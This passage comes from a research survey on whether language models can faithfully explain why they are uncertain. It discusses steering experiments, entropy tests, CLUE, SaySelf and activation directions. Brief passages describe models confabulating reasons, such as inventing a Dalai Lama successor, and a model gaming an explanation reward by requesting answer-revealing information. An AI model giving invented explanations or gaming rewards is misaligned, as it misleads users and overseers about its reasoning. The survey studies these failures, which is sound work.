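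Zou and colleagues also found that one group of attention heads influences whether the model reports a change, and a separate group influences which position it gives. When they gave the first group activations from an injection at one position and the second group activations from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. A model can therefore correctly report a change but give the wrong position.

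There is now fairly good evidence that some models can detect an internal change that isn't visible in the text, but it doesn't settle whether this ability meets Singh and colleagues' second-order requirement. They accept that even passing their three-way test wouldn't prove that it does, because a model could pass by learning the typical signs of each kind of change.

### Planting doubt

If models report uncertainty the way they report injected concepts, they could be right about how unsure they are while only guessing at the reason. The explanation "Records of minor players are sparse" would then be like Qwen's "apple", the answer that comes most easily when the model has detected something but can't identify it. The resemblance is only suggestive, because doubt that arises while a model answers a question may leave more traces it can use to identify the cause than an artificial injection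 does.

Planting doubt itself would be a more direct test, and several studies have done part of that test. Kumaran and colleagues lowered Gemma's confidence ratings by steering, but their prompt didn't ask for reasons. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along emotional directions and found that the models' ratings of their own states changed as expected. But a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different state than with the probe for the state the question asked about. A change in a rating after steering therefore doesn't show that the rating measures the planted state specifically.

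*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) planted doubt in the text instead, by setting the confidence figures attached to a model's reasoning steps to values such as 95% or 10%. The model can read those figures, so it could report the doubt correctly without access to its activations.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) come closer to planting a reason for doubt. They built separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Steering with these directions could make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. They did this to show that the directions affect behaviour, not to test whether the model could explain its doubt.

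No published experiment appears to plant different kinds of uncertainty in a model, ask why it is unsure, and score its answers against the true cause. A test using Braun and colleagues' directions would need care, because those directions come from the model's representations of words that express each kind of doubt, so an accurate answer could come from causal bypassing.

The nearest published case is an example from Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They built a direction for ambiguity by comparing sentences like "John and Anna are married" with clearer versions like "John and Anna are married to each other". They then asked a model to choose the current Dalai Lama's birth year from four options and to mention any ambiguity.

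Without steering, the model answered 1935, reported no ambiguity and gave its confidence as 5 out of 5. With the ambiguity direction added, it still answered 1935, but its confidence fell to 4. Its explanation was that several people had held the title and that in 2011 the Dalai Lama had chosen a successor born in 1965. No such successor exists, and 1965 was one of the other answer options.

The model correctly reported that it had become less sure, and "ambiguous" fairly described what the researchers had added. But it justified this description by inventing a person, apparently based on a year in the question. Nikas and colleagues present the reply as an illustration and do not score explanations. The prompt had also encouraged the model to look for ambiguity, so a single example can't show whether the model recognised the kind of doubt or the added direction made it write about ambiguity.

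## Direct tests of the reasons models give for uncertainty

The model that doubted the Dalai Lama's birth year justified its doubt by citing a successor who doesn't exist, so its explanation was easy to recognize as false. Most stated reasons are harder to check because they might be true. But they imply predictions, which researchers can test without planting anything in the model's activations. For example, if a model is unsure because it lacks some fact, it should become more confident when given that fact.

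### Supplying what the model says it lacks

Suppose a model says it is unsure because of X. A researcher asks the question many times as it stands, then many times with information that removes X, and compares how much the answers vary. Entropy measures this variation:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of replies that give a particular answer, and the sum covers every different answer. Entropy is 0 bits when all the replies agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers.

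A fall in entropy doesn't yet show that X caused the doubt. Relevant information of almost any kind rules out some answers, and for an ideal reasoner it never raises entropy on average. The researcher therefore needs a control, C, which is equally informative but unrelated to the stated reason. The effect to look for is

effect of X = H(question with C) − H(question with X).

A positive value means that removing the stated reason settled the answers more than the control did.

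Take the goalkeeper again, with invented numbers, and suppose the model's doubt really comes from confusing him with another player of the same name.

| Added to the question | 1931 | 1928 | 1934 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.52 bits |
| A sentence identifying which player is meant | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.47 bits |
| Career details that fit both players | 45% | 40% | 15% | 1.46 bits |

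If the model's explanation is "two players had this name", the identifying sentence removes the stated reason and the career details serve as the control. The effect is 1.46 − 0.47 = 0.99 bits, which supports the explanation. If the explanation is instead "records of minor players are sparse", the career details remove the stated reason and the identifying sentence is the control, so the effect is 0.47 − 1.46 = −0.99 bits. Supplying records made almost no difference, while identifying the player made a large one, even though the explanation didn't mention confusion over identity. This would be evidence of confabulation, or at best of a real doubt attributed to the wrong cause.

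It is hard to make the control equally informative, because the researcher can't judge this from the model under test without assuming the result. One solution is to try both additions on other models first and keep only the pairs that help those models equally. The additions should also match in length and style, since Fu and colleagues found that putting unrelated words before a question could sharply lower a model's confidence without making it less accurate.

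The test works badly for questions about a single fact. If the model says only that it doesn't know the goalkeeper's birth year, the missing information is the answer, so supplying it will always remove the doubt. Questions with several steps work better, because the researcher can supply one step and leave the model to work out the rest.

A model can also pass without introspecting, because anyone who knows that shared names cause confusion might guess the right reason from the question. To control for this, a researcher could have a second model guess why the first is unsure, then check whether resolving the guessed source of uncertainty helps as much as resolving the one the first model gave.

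Stated reasons can vary between runs, so it makes sense to ask for them several times before deciding what information to supply. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) studied the reverse question of how certain models are of their explanations. It found that explanations tended to be more faithful when they stayed more consistent across repeated or reworded questions.

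### Training a model to name what would help

*Diagnostic Uncertainty*, a 2025 workshop paper, defines uncertainty using this test. A model counts as uncertain about X if its responses improve significantly once someone tells it X and X comes earliest in its reasoning. In a geometry problem, for instance, the model might say it doesn't know how to find the length of side AB.

Without the condition about order, the description "I don't know the final answer" would always qualify, because having the answer would improve a model's response more than anything else. The condition excludes this description in problems with several steps, where the final answer comes last.

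The training method samples descriptions of uncertainty from the model, keeps those that meet both conditions, trains the model on them and repeats. The researchers tested the results by giving the model the information it claimed to be uncertain about. The trained descriptions led to 8% higher accuracy and a 20% greater reduction in entropy than descriptions from prompting alone.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the test above, and it gives good evidence that a model can learn to name gaps that matter to its answers. The paper takes the result to support the hypothesis that the trained descriptions are more faithful to the model's underlying uncertainty. But the paper compares two sets of hints, and the trained set may simply contain more helpful ones.

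Suppose the geometry problem requires the length of AB and then a long calculation of an area. A model might find the length easily but make mistakes in the calculation. Even though its doubt came from the calculation, telling it the length would still help a little, because it would have one less step to get wrong. Because the training keeps descriptions that lead to large improvements, it could teach the model to ask for whichever early step usually reveals the most about the solution, which a good mathematics teacher could identify without knowing anything about the model.

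Comparing two models would separate these possibilities. Suppose model A says it is unsure of the length and model B says it is unsure of the formula for the area. The researcher gives both pieces of information, one at a time, to both models:

| Information supplied | Fall in A's entropy | Fall in B's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AB | 0.8 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Formula for the area | 0.3 bits | 0.8 bits |

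In this invented result, each model gains an extra 0.5 bits from the information it said it lacked. The length and the formula are equally helpful overall, so a difference in general helpfulness can't explain the pattern. Both models also read the same problem, so an observer who saw only the problem would have no basis for attributing different reasons to them. If both models had gained more from the length, B's stated reason would have failed the test.

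### Conflicting evidence in fact-checking

Uncertainty about a text is easier to study than uncertainty about a remembered fact, because its possible causes are in the text. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method for cases where a model judges a claim from several pieces of evidence that may conflict. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for these three verdicts from a single run.

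CLUE then looks for the passages that influenced the verdict. It picks the last-layer attention head that matters most to the verdict and uses it to measure how strongly words in the claim and in each piece of evidence attend to one another. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words into pairs of passages, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then prompts the model to explain how the three highest-scoring pairs affect its confidence.

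In a second version, the researchers also redirect the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, they multiply the weight on every token outside the chosen passages by 0.01 and then rescale the weights, so these heads attend mostly to the chosen passages.

To test whether the explanations matched the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the claim and evidence. They measured how much each insertion changed the entropy and recorded whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words with larger effects more often, so the score is the correlation between these two measurements.

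| Model and claims | Plain prompt | Passages supplied | Passages supplied, attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, health | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, general | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, health | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B, general | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, health | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

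The plain prompt is the most relevant condition for whether models can explain their own doubt, because the model had to identify, without help from CLUE, the conflicting or supporting passages that shaped its uncertainty. All six correlations were negative. The researchers estimate that the explanations mentioned influential words 3 to 13 percentage points less often than uninfluential ones.

CLUE removed this pattern, and four of the six correlations with redirected attention were statistically significant, but they were very small. At the largest correlation, 0.102, the size of the entropy change accounts for only about 1% of the variation in whether the explanation mentioned the word.

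The score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A sensible explanation might leave out an adjective that affected the verdict, or include one only because it quotes the passage. The score also doesn't account for the direction of the change. If an inserted word made the model more confident but the explanation cited it as a reason for doubt, the explanation would score well despite being wrong.

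Most importantly for the question of introspection, the model is given these reasons in its prompt, after an outside procedure extracts them from its attention and another model labels them. This resembles Song and colleagues' example of a sleeper who learns of a fever from a thermometer. The resulting explanation may be connected to how the model reached its verdict, but it isn't evidence that the model could have found that connection on its own.

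Models didn't always keep to the reasons they received, either. On health claims with redirected attention, Qwen's explanations covered only 44% of the supplied pairs of passages, the best result for any model. Of the pairs Qwen's explanations mentioned, 53% were not among those supplied.

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank explanations of 40 claims from the plain prompt and the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, close to the 67% expected from random ranking, since two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The results were somewhat better for helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76%), and the researchers report that each version ranked above the plain prompt. The version with the highest faithfulness scores did slightly worse on overall quality than the other version.

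CLUE also restricts every explanation in advance to agreement or conflict in the evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can also come from insufficient evidence, gaps in the model's knowledge, or conflicts between the evidence and what the model learned in training. Their test therefore can't show whether a model would cite conflicting evidence when its uncertainty had another cause.

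The resolve-the-reason test would be easy to add. A researcher could edit one of the conflicting passages cited in the explanation to remove the conflict, then measure the entropy again. As a control, they could resolve a different conflict that isn't cited. If the explanation is faithful, resolving the cited conflict should lower the entropy more.

Such tests are useful in practice because people seem to like these explanations. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 user study that found people considered explanations of a model's uncertainty more helpful than its verdict and a number alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis that includes CLUE, warns that unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence in what a model tells them.

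### Reasons drawn from disagreeing answers

A model answering from memory may give conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly, even though it has no conflicting passages to cite. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a Mistral model to describe these disagreements. They asked it about 90,000 questions, 100 times each, then grouped similar responses and kept one from each group. GPT-4 compared the remaining responses and wrote a short account of why the model was uncertain.

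The researchers told GPT-4 to write in the first person, as if it were the model being trained, and not to mention that there were several responses. They then trained the model to give an answer, a reason like GPT-4's and a confidence rating. The "I" in these reasons is therefore a format the model learned from GPT-4's text.

An example in GPT-4's instructions shows how a guess about the cause can enter the training data. The question concerns an actress in the film *Sky High*, and the model's answers name three different people. The example reason correctly describes the model as unsure which actress is meant and lists the alternatives. It then adds that the model is confusing voice roles with on-screen appearances. One answer mentions a voice role, but nothing in the answers shows that this confusion caused the disagreement.

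Xu and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how faithful stated reasons are. GPT-4 read each reason alongside a sample of the model's answers and their frequencies, then rated out of 10 how well the reason explained the inconsistency among the answers. On the kind of question used in training, SaySelf's reasons averaged 8.3, compared with 6.5 for the untrained model. SaySelf also scored higher on four of the five other question sets. It scored lower (5.5, compared with 5.9) on a set of true-or-false questions, which offered few distinct answers to compare.

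This score is better than a rating of plausibility alone because it compares the reason with what the model does. But it mainly checks where the answers differ, not why. "I'm unsure whether he was born in 1931 or 1928" would correctly describe the goalkeeper answers whether they differed because records were lacking or because two players shared a name.

GPT-4 both wrote the training reasons and graded the results, so it may have given higher scores to reasons written in its own style. Grading each reason against the answers to a different question would be a useful control. If those mismatched reasons scored nearly as well, the scores would mostly reflect wording general enough to fit many questions.

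SaySelf still has some merit as a form of self-report. The trained model writes its reason after giving one answer, without seeing the other answers it might have given. When it correctly names the likely alternatives, it conveys information about its own range of answers. But another model might guess the same alternatives from the question, and Xu and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

One of their examples would suit the resolve-the-reason test well. The answer depended on which town contains the Howard Centre, and the model's responses included Letchworth, founded in 1903, and Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. The model's stated reason for its uncertainty was the location. A researcher could supply the correct town in one set of trials and both founding dates, without the location, in another. If the stated reason is right, only the location should make the answers consistent,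 whereas if the model was actually confusing the dates, only the dates should.

SaySelf writes its reason before its confidence rating, so the reason can influence the rating. When Xu and colleagues left the reasons out of the training, the AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.50 on the kind of question used in training. Writing down the alternatives may give the model something useful to base its rating on. The rating would then depend partly on the stated reason, but this wouldn't establish that the reason explains why the answers varied.

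### Rewarding reasons that sound valid

Fu and colleagues' training also rewards explanations, but it doesn't compare them with the model's behaviour. In the last stage, the model reasons briefly, says whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. If it correctly says that it can't answer, another language model judges the explanation:

reward for the explanation = +a if the judge accepts it as valid, −b if the judge doesn't,

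where a and b are fixed positive amounts. Other parts of the reward penalise wrong answers and refusals to answer questions the model could have got right. These penalties discourage the model from avoiding difficult questions just to collect the reward for an explanation.

The judge's decision depends on the question and the explanation, not on what made the model fail. "Records of minor players are sparse" would probably earn the reward for almost any obscure footballer, even one with plentiful records whose name the model has confused with another. This trains the model to give plausible explanations. Some will be accurate, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but the reward does not favor the accurate explanation when a more familiar one would also satisfy the judge.

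Eikema and colleagues' training avoids this problem for the level of uncertainty, because it derives the correct hedge from the model's own repeated answers. A reward for reasons could similarly use the entropy difference described above. The model would receive a higher reward when resolving its stated reason reduced the entropy of its answers more than a matched control did.

A model could exploit such a reward by asking for information that gives away the answer. *Diagnostic Uncertainty* limits this by requiring the model to name the earliest gap. Comparing how the requested information affects two models would also help, since information that gives away the answer should help both.

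### Reasons that a model acts on

Another way to judge a reason is to see whether it helps the model correct itself. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates its confidence before and after attempting a problem and gives a written reason for the second rating. A separate classifier uses the ratings to decide whether the model should try again. If so, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working. On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, the system raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%.

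That improvement could come from choosing the right problems to retry or the best answer among several attempts, so it doesn't show that the reasons were accurate. A smaller experiment on 100 questions removed the earlier answers, ratings and reasons from the model's input. Accuracy was 45%, compared with 47% for the full system, a difference of two questions. Because the experiment removed all three together, even a large difference would not have shown how much the reasons contributed.

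The confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 0.27 across problems, but typically only 0.05 across attempts at the same problem. They therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of the problem much more than the faults of a particular attempt. The reasons attached to the ratings call for some caution, because they could identify such faults or could be general remarks about what makes the problem hard.

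Cao and colleagues' system would make it easy to test whether Claude's reasons contain information that isn't obvious from its attempt. In some retries, researchers could keep the previous answer and rating but replace the reason with one that a different model wrote after reading the same attempt. If Claude's own reasons led to more corrections, they would probably contain such information. If both models' reasons worked equally well, Claude's might still be useful, but they would provide no evidence of introspection, just as Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 provided none.

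### Reading the kind of doubt from activations

All of these methods infer the cause of doubt from text or behaviour. Braun and colleagues instead try to read it from the model's activations, using the directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty that they used for steering. Researchers might therefore be able to compare the reason a model states with the one read from its activations.

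They build the directions from published lists of words, such as "ambiguous" and "unclear" for ambiguity or "contradictory" and "inconsistent" for conflicting evidence. For each word, they find the direction in the activations that would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word later. They average the directions for each kind of doubt, subtract an average for words that express certainty, and adjust the four results so that they are at right angles to one another. Measuring the activations along each direction gives a score for each kind of doubt at every token.

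The main evaluation tested the level of uncertainty, not its source. Braun and colleagues combined the four readings into one score and multiplied it by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Across three reasoning models and four sets of questions, this product separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for entropy alone. A model could misidentify the kind of doubt every time without changing the AUROC, as long as the combined score stayed the same.

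Better evidence that models distinguish kinds of doubt comes from pairs of prompts. Each pair contains one prompt with a particular problem and another in which the researchers have removed it:

| Kind of doubt | Prompt with the problem | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two vans have different capacities, and "it" was three-quarters full | The prompt says which van |
| Missing information | A shipment's handling cost was never recorded | The prompt gives the cost |
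| Conflicting evidence | Two equally reliable documents give different opening balances | The documents agree |

Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of clear and problematic prompts for each kind of doubt, avoiding words such as "uncertain". They subtracted the activations for the clear prompts from those for the problematic ones, then looked for the words that best matched the difference. In Qwen3.5, the best matches included "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence, and "cannot" and "unable to" for missing information. Random directions produced weaker matches and no meaningful words.

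These differences overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 between the three kinds (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Much of what the activations contain may therefore be a general signal that something is wrong with the question. The researchers also took these readings at the end of the model's written reasoning, when the model might already have written that the question was ambiguous, so its activations could reflect that text. Readings from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, would be a better check on its stated reasons.

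Comparing these readings with the model's explanation risks a similar circularity. Because the directions come from words, an ambiguity reading that rises just before the model says "the question is ambiguous" may only reflect the words the model is about to produce.

The pairs of prompts may be more useful than the readings because they let researchers remove a known cause of uncertainty. For example, a question about the two vans could also include two documents that disagree about a van's capacity. The researcher would ask the model why it was unsure, then rewrite the question twice, once to say which van was meant and once to make the documents agree. The change that lowered the entropy more would show the main cause of that model's doubt.

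Both problems would be visible in the text, so any competent reader could mention one of them. A model passes the test if it names the problem that affects its own answers, especially when another model, given the same question, is more affected by the other problem. Readings along Braun and colleagues' directions, taken at the end of the original question, could then be scored against the same result. This would show whether the directions identify the cause of doubt or only the words a model is likely to use for it.
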